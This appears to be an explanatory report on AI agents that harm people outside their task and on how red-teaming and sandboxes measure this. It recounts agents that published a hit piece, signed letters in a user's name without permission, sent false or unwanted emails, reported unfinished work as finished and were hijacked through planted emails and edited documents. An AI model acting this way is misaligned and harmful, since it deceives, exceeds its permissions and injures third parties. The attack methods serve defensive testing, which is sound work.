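Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to the library's code. Shambaugh judged that the proposal came from an AI agent and closed it. The agent, also called MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

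The person running the agent later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the account on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

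The agent also had a personality file, which included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The file contained nothing about attacking people and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

How far the agent acted by itself is uncertain. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he showed that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that a program was running the account, but much weaker evidence about who decided to attack, since the operator could have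 messaged the agent at any time and nobody else has seen those messages. 404 Media calls the agent "alleged", and notes that much of the supposed agent activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, came from people.

Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters little to victims, because harassment that is easy to produce and can't be traced is bad either way. But autonomy does matter for forecasting. If the operator ordered the post, it was deliberate misuse, and how often that happens depends on how many people want to harass someone. If the operator didn't order it, similar posts could come from any agent given a blog, a combative personality and no supervision.

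### Hannah Fry's agent with a bank card

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent called Cass using OpenClaw, the free software that also ran the agent MJ Rathbun. They gave Cass email, social media accounts and a payment card, and about two weeks to work (Human Resources Director, *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself*, 2026).

Cass was first asked to report a pothole in Greenwich, London. It sent a complaint to an address it had found, then also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. De Boer adds in *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* that Cass used its own email address and did not have Fry's permission to use her name.

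Cass did more harm with its email account than with its bank card. When Fry's team asked it to buy 50 paperclips, websites' checks for automated visitors blocked every purchase, though Cass ran up more than $100 in AI usage charges while trying. It then designed a mug and opened an online shop. The team told Cass they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass sold nothing, despite sending out a stream of messages and social media posts, including a pitch to the Science Museum and an email telling a newspaper's technology editor about its deadline.

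Fry's team created that pressure on purpose, and few employers would threaten to delete their assistant. The letter to the member of Parliament is more worrying for ordinary users, because it followed from a narrow, everyday request with no threat. In another test, Fry posed as a stranger and talked Cass into publishing its passwords, but that is closer to hijacking than to unintended harm.

### The emails to Bruce Schneier

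The security expert Bruce Schneier received two emails from self-described AI agents in 2026 and published them in full that September in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first sender, which signed itself Tenner, said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its operator had given it three rules, none of which concerned writing to strangers: not to borrow the operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human when someone sincerely asked.

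Tenner wrote to Schneier about the obstacles it had met, such as puzzles meant to block automated visitors and websites that refused new accounts. The second agent described a survey of website sign-up forms. Eight of the forms contained instructions meant to catch AI systems, seven in plain view and one in characters that people cannot see. Neither agent asked for money, although the second suggested that Schneier might link to its work.

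Tenner wrote that it had set up its own mail server on a rented computer, and that other servers had accepted six of its seven messages. If so, it could send email without an email tool from its operator. A developer who relied on its list of tools to judge how it could contact people would have missed email.

Tenner's account of itself may not be true. When a reader suggested that people might be posing as agents, Schneier answered "Possibly" and said that both emails read like AI writing. Even if a model wrote every word, a person may have chosen the recipient. A similar case did involve a real agent. Fast Company reports that the philosopher Henry Shevlin received an email from an agent about one of his recent papers, and that a Stanford student came forward as its builder nearly a month later.

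### Why innocent goals lead to unwanted messages

Several of these goals were vague, and nobody had told the agents which methods were acceptable. An agent told to "reduce global poverty" could try many things, and sending email is one of the easiest for an agent with a computer and a few hours. Precise goals would not have prevented every case, since one involved the precise task of reporting a pothole.

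The agents also tended to count whatever was easiest to count. The AI Village organisers asked for confirmed appreciation, but an agent has to wait for other people to give it, whereas it can check its sent folder in seconds. GPT-5.2, another agent in the Village, put "no reply needed" in the subject line of a thank-you email, which made it less likely to get the confirmation it was supposed to seek.

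Scoring an agent on a single measure can also encourage deception. At AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs presented a simulated business in which the score was the money left after a year. Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer that it would refund her $3.50, then debated whether to ignore her.

Once an agent had written something false, the error could persist through its notes and other agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues also found agents that reported unfinished tasks as finished. A later session or another agent may build on such a report.

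These set-ups did not require the agents to find out whether anyone wanted to hear from them. Three checks confirmed that the thank-you emails had been sent, but there was no check on whether the recipients wanted them. AI Village now requires its agents to get human approval before contacting real people, because the agents often overestimated how valuable their messages would be to the recipient, or did not consider it at all.

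More recent models still behave in these ways in tests. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) asked six assistants to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline had passed. Simulated recipients answered all their messages. In 15 simulated days, xAI's Grok 4.7 sent 187 emails, 50 of them to the office of one member of Parliament. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the user's mother's illness and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. The user's goal was clear and innocent but impossible to achieve, and the assistants had no rule for when to give up.

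### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These cases are known because somebody noticed and publicized them. Pike and Schneier are well known, Shambaugh has a blog, and Fry made a video. Someone without an audience who got an odd email from an agent would probably delete it, and the incident would go unreported. Nobody knows how many runs by similar agents ended without an unwanted message either, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

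The AI Village emails come closest to a countable sample, but they don't support a comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, while the Claude agents each sent dozens, with many false claims. A model that put a falsehood in 30 per cent of its emails would still have about an 8 per cent chance of sending seven truthful ones in a row. The Claude agents also often sent five to ten emails about the puzzle game before they began making things up, so Gemini may have stopped before it reached that point.

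The 300 emails were not separate tests, because four agents wrote them while sharing a chat and rereading their own notes. Sonnet 4.5 misread one reply from Heifer, and that mistake produced dozens of the false claims. If it had read the reply correctly, the share of false emails might have been quite different. The number of failures also depends on whether an email to an invented address counts as one, since most of the 300 reached nobody.

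AI Village has since opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could count how often its agents contacted strangers or made false claims. That would give a real failure rate for those agents, but the organisers chose the agents' goals partly to see what would happen. An assistant that handles invoices for a shop has different tasks and supervision, so its rate could be far lower, or it could be higher if the assistant has many unpaid invoices to chase.

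## What can red-teaming find before release?

The organisers of AI Village learned from recipients' complaints that their agents would spam people. Red-teaming is meant to find such failures before release. In tests with simulated tools, red-teamers have got agents to disclose medical records, send phishing emails and buy a gun for a 14-year-old.

These results show which harmful actions are possible, but not how often they will happen. Developers can often block the methods that worked. Red-teaming is much better at finding hijackings than spam and fraud, because a spammer's requests can look like ordinary business.

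### How testers attack an agent

Suppose a team is red-teaming the assistant with the email account and the payment card. The team first lists outcomes that must not happen, in terms that someone can check. One might be "The assistant sends a login code to an address outside the user's contacts", which a program can look for in the sent folder, whereas "The assistant leaks data" is too vague to check.

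The team then gives the assistant its tools, usually simulated, and the attackers start. In a direct attack, they type to the assistant as a user would and try to talk it into breaking its rules. In an indirect attack, they try to hijack it through something it reads.

The attackers may be staff, hired experts or members of the public competing for prizes. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours attacking OpenAI's GPT-5. Programs can also carry out attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) built a system that constantly attacks its Gemini models, because searching for weaknesses by hand is slow and the models change quickly.

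Next, somebody scores what the agent did as well as what it wrote. A hijacked assistant can send a stranger the login code and then give its user a good summary of the morning's email. Another agent may agree to run a scam but fail to send anything.

Finally, the developer fixes the weaknesses the red team found, perhaps by retraining the model, adding a filter or removing a tool. The red team then repeats its earlier attacks to see whether the fixes worked, and looks for new attacks because a fix can create another weakness.

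### Agents that people ask to do harm

*AgentHarm* (2024), an early standard test for deliberate misuse, contains 110 malicious tasks in categories such as fraud and harassment. Each task needs several tool calls, so an agent cannot complete it just by writing harmful text. Leading models at the time often complied without being jailbroken.

*AgentHarm* also measured how well agents carried out the tasks. A jailbreak, a wording that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, is not much use to a criminal if it also makes the model too incoherent to finish the task. A test that counted only refusals would miss this. The researchers kept 30 per cent of the tasks private so that models could not learn them in advance.

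Developers now run similar tests themselves and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a test of the company's coding agent. Testers gave the agent 61 malicious requests, such as to write malware, and 61 permitted ones that sound suspicious, such as to check a website for security holes. They ran each request ten times.

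Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent of the malicious runs and helped with 98.4 per cent of the permitted ones. Opus 5, an earlier model, refused 83.6 per cent and helped with 99.7 per cent. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent on the first. Mythos 5.1 still failed to refuse about 59 of the 610 malicious runs, and a user who is refused can try again.

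A second test used tasks closer to spam. Anthropic gave agents control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or "scaled abuse". Mythos 5.1, the newer model, refused 85.7 per cent of them (all but 16), while Opus 5 refused 93.75 per cent. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so they measure how often the models themselves refuse, not how much misuse the products would allow.

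Testers can also measure how much harm a model could do if it didn't refuse. In another of Anthropic's tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced training against harmful behaviour ran two simulated social-media campaigns, one to discourage people from voting and the other to inflame social divisions. It had to create accounts, post for several simulated weeks and continue when the platform banned it. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Opus 5. The normally trained version of Mythos 5.1 refused both tasks.

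Those scores are close to the maximum, so the test can no longer measure much improvement. Its targets were also simulated users played by Claude. Anthropic therefore called the evidence inconclusive on whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous manipulation, which depends partly on winning the trust of real people. But the test shows that the model can do the clerical work of a large deceptive campaign, and the main thing preventing most users from using it that way is its refusal to help.

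Other companies give less precise results. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask an agent to commit fraud. It also reports that Astra improved on difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, without refusing harmless requests more often. These are comparisons with an earlier model, so a reader needs both models' failure rates to know how much fraud remains possible.

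Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* presents its safety results as changes in percentage points from an earlier model. A five-point drop could mean a failure rate fell from 45 per cent to 40, or from six per cent to one. The results come from automated tests, not from human red-teamers.

### The 2025 hijacking competition

The largest early test of agents under attack was a public competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the security company Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes to anyone who could make agents break their rules. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, whose names the organisers hid.

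The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. In one, a shopping agent had been told that its user was 14 and that it must not sell the user a gun. Attackers found several ways to make it buy one, even when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in the contest. An AI system judged each attempt first, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes settled appeals.

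More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1 per cent. For forbidden actions, such as an improper purchase, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 per cent. An agent that refuses a user's request to misbehave may therefore still follow a stranger's instructions in an email.

Even this simple success rate depends on how it is calculated. In this contest, about 3.4 per cent of all attempts succeeded, but the average success rate per session was 12.7 per cent.

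The researchers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attack per scenario made the model break the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. The rates are high partly because the researchers had chosen attacks already known to work. More strikingly, the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

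Attacks that beat a resistant model tended to beat less resistant ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. A developer can therefore collect attacks on existing products and predict that some will work on the model it is about to release, which gives it a fairly specific forecast of the kinds of attack to expect.

The researchers found little sign that larger or more capable models were consistently harder to hijack. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports on a later contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others, and again the more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack.

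### Old attacks and new ones

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a smaller set of tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting hijacking. The institute used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent works in a simulated office, travel service, chat system or bank and comes across planted instructions.

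The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks aimed at this model. They used some of the office tasks to develop the attacks and others to test them, which guards against attacks that work only on the tasks used to develop them. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

The model was the same in both tests, so the rise from 11 to 81 per cent came entirely from the new attacks. These attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about how a company has set up its agent.

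The institute also looked at five hijacking tasks separately. One was to send an innocuous email to a stranger. Another was to find everyone the user was meeting that day and send each of them a phishing email with their name in it. The hijackings succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied greatly from task to task. The tasks also differ in severity, so a low success rate for stealing all of a user's files may deserve more attention than a high rate for sending a harmless email.

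When the institute tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, because an attack that fails against a model once may succeed when repeated.

### Hijacking results for recent models

Anthropic also reports results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from more recent contests. It contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, with goals such as stealing data or moving money. An attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most others.

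Claude's lead looks large, although the comparison is not quite even. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with other filters on but without their special protection against hijacking, while it tested the other companies' models as the public gets them, with whatever protection that includes. Anthropic has since released a newer version of the model, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

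OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 follow the pattern of the 2025 competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed directly into a chat, which rarely worked. In its review of earlier cards, VentureBeat noted that Google had called Gemini 3 more resistant to hijacking than previous models without publishing absolute success rates for attacks.

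Each of these figures applies only to the combination of model, filters and tools that was tested. When a filter in Fable 5.1 flags a request as possibly related to cyberattacks or dangerous biology, it can pass the request to an older model to answer. In one coding test, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 gave 95 per cent of the valid responses, so the score published for Fable 5.1 was mostly a score for Opus 4.8.

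Test settings can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" (without written reasoning before the answer) had included that reasoning. OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test for a similar reason. A week later it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the same system card. An always-on agent may read and do things that never came up in a chat window, so tests of Astra alone are not enough.

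### What a successful attack proves

A single successful attack in testing shows that an assistant can be made to send a login code to a stranger, no matter how many attempts failed first or how strange the attacker's wording was. The developer can start a repair from the record of that run, which includes the text the model read and the tool it called.

The same success is poor evidence of how often customers' assistants will send login codes to strangers. In rough terms,

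harmful runs = N × a × s

where N is the number of runs, a is the share of runs in which the agent meets an attack, and s is the chance that the attack works. Suppose the assistant completes a million runs a month and s is one per cent. If one run in 10,000 contains an attack, the developer should expect about one hijacking a month. If one run in a hundred does, it should expect about a hundred.

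Red-teaming gives some information about s and almost none about a. Its estimate of s also comes from unusual attackers. The 2025 competitors wanted prize money, received immediate feedback and could try as often as they liked without being reported to the police. Some real criminals are less skilled, and some have more time and stronger reasons to succeed.

A developer also cannot estimate *a* just once, because attackers turn to whatever methods are working. As Anthropic points out, someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them. If such an email began to work reliably, many more people would send it, and both *a* and *s* would rise. For the same reason, a low rate of attacks in the first month after release is weak evidence about the rate in the sixth month.

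The formula also works for deliberate misuse, with *a* as the share of runs in which the user wants something harmful. Refusal tests don't measure that share, because their designers choose how many malicious requests to include. In Anthropic's coding test, exactly half the requests were malicious.

### Can developers repair what red-teamers find?

A developer may reply that a long list of successful attacks is good news, because its engineers can now fix the weaknesses those attacks exposed and make the released product safer than the one tested.

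The attacks collected in the 2025 competition largely fail against at least one newer model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports a success rate of 0.1 per cent for one attempt on Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 18 per cent on the slightly older Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate stayed near zero even after a hundred attempts.

Developers can also fix flaws quickly after release. In 2026 a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the model returned with a new classifier, a program that sorts requests and blocks suspicious ones. The classifier stopped the jailbreak technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

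But these results concern attacks the developer already knew about, and a real attacker can change the attack once a fix blocks it. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also uses Shade, a program from Gray Swan that attacks models and learns from its failed attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models.

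Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that hijacked each model with reasoning switched on. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's "probes" added, which check what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
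| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 to the first attacker, but the stronger attacker hijacked it more easily than any of the other three models. Red-team scores can therefore mislead customers about which model is safer, as well as about how safe each one is.

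The stronger attacker also exposed a conflict between two safeguards. All of its successes against Fable 5.1 came when the filter for dangerous requests had passed the work to the older model, and none came in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may be partly because the filter passes on requests that look like cyberattacks, which may have left Fable 5.1 with attacks that were easier to resist. Even so, a measure meant to stop criminal users seems to have made some innocent users' agents easier to hijack. Testing the two safeguards separately could have missed this problem, which Anthropic says it is working on.

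The high rates in the table don't predict how often real attacks would succeed, because Shade practised on the same scenarios in which Gray Swan tested it and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. NIST's results weaken this reassurance somewhat, because attacks developed in a simulated office also worked in a simulated bank. The probes cut the rate for Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

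The defences worked better in other settings. In 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 agents that operate a computer through its screen, the first version of Shade succeeded twice. In a test of web browsing, no attack succeeded once Anthropic turned on its full protection, which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions. But the browsing attacks came from testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the new model and its defences, so their failure is weaker evidence that the defences work than the two successes in 2,800 attempts.

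Fixing the weaknesses that red-teaming finds can also block legitimate use. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's filters to block some harmless requests because it wanted a wider margin of safety while it improved the filters. Developers can stop more attacks by blocking more legitimate work, but at some point customers will switch off the protection or use another product.

Fixing the weaknesses that red-teaming finds does reduce the harm from those particular attacks, but the next attack may still succeed. The best evidence that a fix works is that attackers who know about it and have time to work around it still have little success.

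### Harm that no single session shows

When an agent is hijacked, a single run usually contains evidence of it, such as a payment that the user did not request. A single run often contains no such evidence of spam or fraud, so red-teamers may have nothing to score and developers may have nothing to fix.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to email 20 people a polite reminder that an invoice is due, with a payment link. Thousands of honest businesses send that email every week. If the invoices are invented, the email is fraud, but the assistant cannot tell this from the request. The user may add that all 20 are existing customers, but the assistant cannot check. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept such unverifiable claims of authorisation.

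A refusal test avoids this difficulty by making the bad intention plain. In Anthropic's campaign test, the instructions openly asked for an operation to discourage voters, so the normally trained model had a clear reason to refuse. A political consultant with the same aim could ask for 50 sympathetic characters, a posting schedule and some short messages about how disappointing a candidate has been. A model's refusal of the open request is weak evidence that it would also refuse the consultant's.

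Sometimes the content of a request reveals its purpose. When testers asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel that included a deceptive phone call about polling places, it wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. In another conversation, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. Mythos 5.1 kept refusing, but in its refusals it described how to assemble such a list. A grader who counted refusals would have recorded a success, even though the user got useful information.

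Unlike the phone script, an invoice reminder does not reveal its purpose. The harm may also come only from the total number of emails. A criminal who wants to send 20,000 emails could open 100 accounts, use each for ten sessions and send 20 emails per session. Each session would look like the work of a small shop. A rule that blocked sessions with 20 emails would also block the shop, and the criminal could avoid it by sending 15 per session.

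The same thing happened with the Chinese dating apps, where each chat looked like one from an ordinary companion app. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor when danger "emerges from the broader context" rather than from an explicit request. That should help when the model can see the context, for example when a user reveals the scam in the third message and asks for the email in the tenth, but it can't help when the context is in another account.

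A criminal can also divide the work among different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They broke harmful tasks into parts, gave the difficult but innocent parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and gave the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that does not. In some experiments a person divided the task, and in others the weaker model wrote innocent questions for the stronger one and used the answers to complete the original task.

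Combining a strong model with a weak one produced insecure code, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets far more often than using either model alone. The strong model tended to refuse the whole task, and the weak one was not capable enough to do it. A red team that tested only the strong model could have correctly reported that it had never produced anything malicious.

A forecaster wants to know how much harm will follow from releasing the strong model, even if the model did nothing wrong by answering innocent questions that a textbook or a human expert might also have answered. A useful test would measure what the weaker model can do alone and with the strong model's help, and report the difference. For phishing the difference may be small, because downloadable models can already write convincing personal emails. It could be much larger for tasks that need long and skilled work.

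Testers can extend red-teaming by letting one attacker use many accounts and several models, hide their purpose, and be judged on the combined result. They would still have to guess how real criminals divide their work. After release, a provider can look for accounts that send similar messages or share a payment card, but it will not see the part of the job that a criminal does with a downloaded model on a private computer.

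## How well does a sandbox stand in for the real world?

Testers usually attack an agent in a sandbox. The isolation protects the public, but it also removes much of what the agent would encounter after release, such as people annoyed by its messages, years of old email and other people's agents. Sandbox tests can show that an agent will take a harmful action in particular circumstances, but they show much less about how far the harm would go. A tester who measures the wrong thing can also miss the harm altogether.

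In one test, a note planted in an email led a team of agents to change a supplier's bank details in seven of 40 runs. The attacker received no money in any run, so a tester who counted only stolen payments would have passed the team.

### Tools imitated by another model

The easiest kind of sandbox to build contains no working email or banking software. When the agent calls its email tool, a second language model reads the call and writes what a real tool might have returned, such as a confirmation or a list of unread messages. ToolEmu, a test from 2023, worked this way. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that ToolEmu measured how well agents coped with vague instructions and also used a model to score the results.

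This design is useful for finding unintended harm in settings for which nobody has built a test, because a tester can describe a new tool in a paragraph instead of programming it. In one afternoon, a tester can try an assistant with tools for a bank, a pharmacy and a heating system.

A sandbox in which a model imitates the tools is a poor way to test for hijacking. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that planted text may also mislead the model that imitates the tools or the one that scores the run. If the scoring model follows the planted instructions, it may record a successful attack as a safe run. The imitation may also be convincing but inaccurate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a model could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones, but a plausible reply from a simulated bank may still differ from what a real bank's software would do.

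### Working copies of email and banking software

AgentDojo, the public test that NIST used for its hijacking experiments, simulates its environments with ordinary programs. The office environment stores an inbox, a calendar and files, which the agent's tools read and change. In the banking environment, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, while planted text instructs it to send as much money as possible to an attacker. One program then checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether the attack succeeded. Both compare the stored data before and after the run, so hostile text can't change how they score it. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and paired each with every attacker's goal in the same environment, which gave 629 test cases.

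Testing with working tools exposes failures that a chat test would miss. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse a request in words but attempt the forbidden tool call anyway. When its instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted the forbidden call in 79.3 per cent of the cases where it refused in words. Claude did so in 1.0 per cent of its refusals when its instructions stressed safety.

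A low rate of successful attacks can be misleading. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, because weaker ones often tried to follow the planted instruction but failed. A sandbox can also contain mistakes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that in a bill-paying task, the planted text overwrote the bill, so the agent could not have paid it even if it had resisted the attack.

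A bigger problem is that AgentDojo's tasks are short and simple. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AgentDyn* that they average 3.49 steps and 1.38 applications, and that only six of the 97 require the agent to revise its plan. A defence can therefore score well by forbidding any change of plan, or by ignoring every instruction in a file or web page. In real work some of those instructions are useful, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that include such helpful instructions and average 7.10 steps and 3.17 applications. Almost all of the ten defences they tried either let too many attacks through or stopped the agent from doing its job.

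The result also depends on where the tester plants the hostile text. Most tests put it in a tool's output. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put the same text in the tool's description instead. The attack success rate rose from 8.8 to 74.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash and fell from 54.9 to 6.8 per cent against GPT-4.1. Across the 13 models tested, the change reversed which model was safer in 35 of the 78 possible pairs. For the median model, testing only the tool's output understated the higher of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points. The large errors came from a few models, but a developer has to test both places to find out whether its own model is one of them.

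Newer tests add more of what an agent would find on a real computer. A US government extension, *agentdojo inspect*, adds large-scale data theft and a command-line terminal. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents use real tools on invented inboxes, web pages and bank accounts that keep their contents between steps. It scores separately whether the agent caused harm, whether it noticed the attack and whether it finished the user's task. Agents that caused no harm had often failed to notice the attack. A harmless run in which the agent missed the attack is weak evidence of safety, because a small change to the attack might make it work.

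### Seven changed accounts and no stolen payments

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an accounts department built from five agents. An email agent reads suppliers' messages and passes their invoices to an invoice agent, which checks them against the firm's orders and receipts. A third agent approves payments and a fourth makes them. The fifth, a coordinator, takes requests from the user and keeps the bank's list of payees. The underlying software, seL4, blocks any tool call an agent lacks permission to make, so the email agent can read the inbox but not pay anyone.

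The test email came from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice for a genuine order and a notice that the supplier had a new bank account. It also contained instructions for any AI assistant to change the account in the bank's records before anyone approved the invoice. Two other suppliers had sent legitimate invoices. The user asked the coordinator to process the mailbox, and Alhindi repeated this 40 times, restarting the whole system each time.

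In 23 of the 40 runs, the email agent and the invoice agent passed the note along until it reached the coordinator. In seven runs, the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one of those it also replaced the two honest suppliers' accounts. The attacker got nothing because the agents had already approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment to the supplier would have gone to the new account.

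| What the tester counts | Runs out of 40 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the attacker | 0 | 0% |
| Changes to a supplier's account | 7 | 17.5% |
| Notes that reached the coordinator | 23 | 57.5% |

All three rates describe the same runs. Restarting the system made the runs comparable, but it also meant that no run lasted until the next invoice. If each run had covered a second month, with another genuine invoice from the same supplier, some of the seven changed accounts would probably have led to stolen payments.

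Alhindi had found the weakness before running the agents. Meta's Rule of Two, a rule of thumb, allows an agent at most two of three properties: reading text from untrusted sources, reaching private data, and changing things or sending them out. Each of the five agents followed the rule on its own, so a tester who examined them one at a time would have missed the weakness. But Alhindi traced which agents could pass text to which others, and found that a supplier's words could reach four agents that could also see private data and act on it.

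Tracing the permissions predicted the kind of misuse, and the 40 runs measured how often it happened. That rate applies only to one small model (GPT-4o mini), one team and one attack email. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and nobody's account changed.

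### Six agents in a closed laboratory

A sandbox that only copies software leaves out the people who can lie to an agent, wear it down or return the next day with a better story. To study this, Shapira and colleagues gave six agents real email accounts and access to Discord, a group-chat service, for two weeks in February 2026. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine and ran on OpenClaw, the free agent software that also ran MJ Rathbun and Cass. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

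One agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's email, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank account and medical details. Another, Ash, gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails. A researcher then changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused to obey, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and deleted its own memory and instruction files.

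In a slower attack, a researcher made a friendly suggestion that Ash help write a constitution for the chat group. Ash saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which agents were supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the rules and Ash eventually complied in every case.

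The laboratory also produced unplanned harm. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and the agent kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop.

Agents resisted several attempts at misuse. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher presented the request. In another test, an agent refused to spread hostile instructions to other agents. It also refused to give out restricted technical information, despite more than 14 variations of a trick using fake authorisation tags. The agent Jarvis refused to alter stored emails, although it had access to the files.

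Some of the successes were fragile. Two agents, Doug and Mira, correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. But they checked the claim by asking that Discord account. If the story had been true, the impostor would have reassured them. Doug also warned Mira about a researcher's suspicious requests, and Mira promised to refuse them in future, but Shapira's team found no record of the new policy in its memory files.

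A closed laboratory is useful mainly because it can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has written a test for. The attack through a new private channel worked only because Ash could not see from that channel what had happened in the old one. A test with a single conversation would not have found it.
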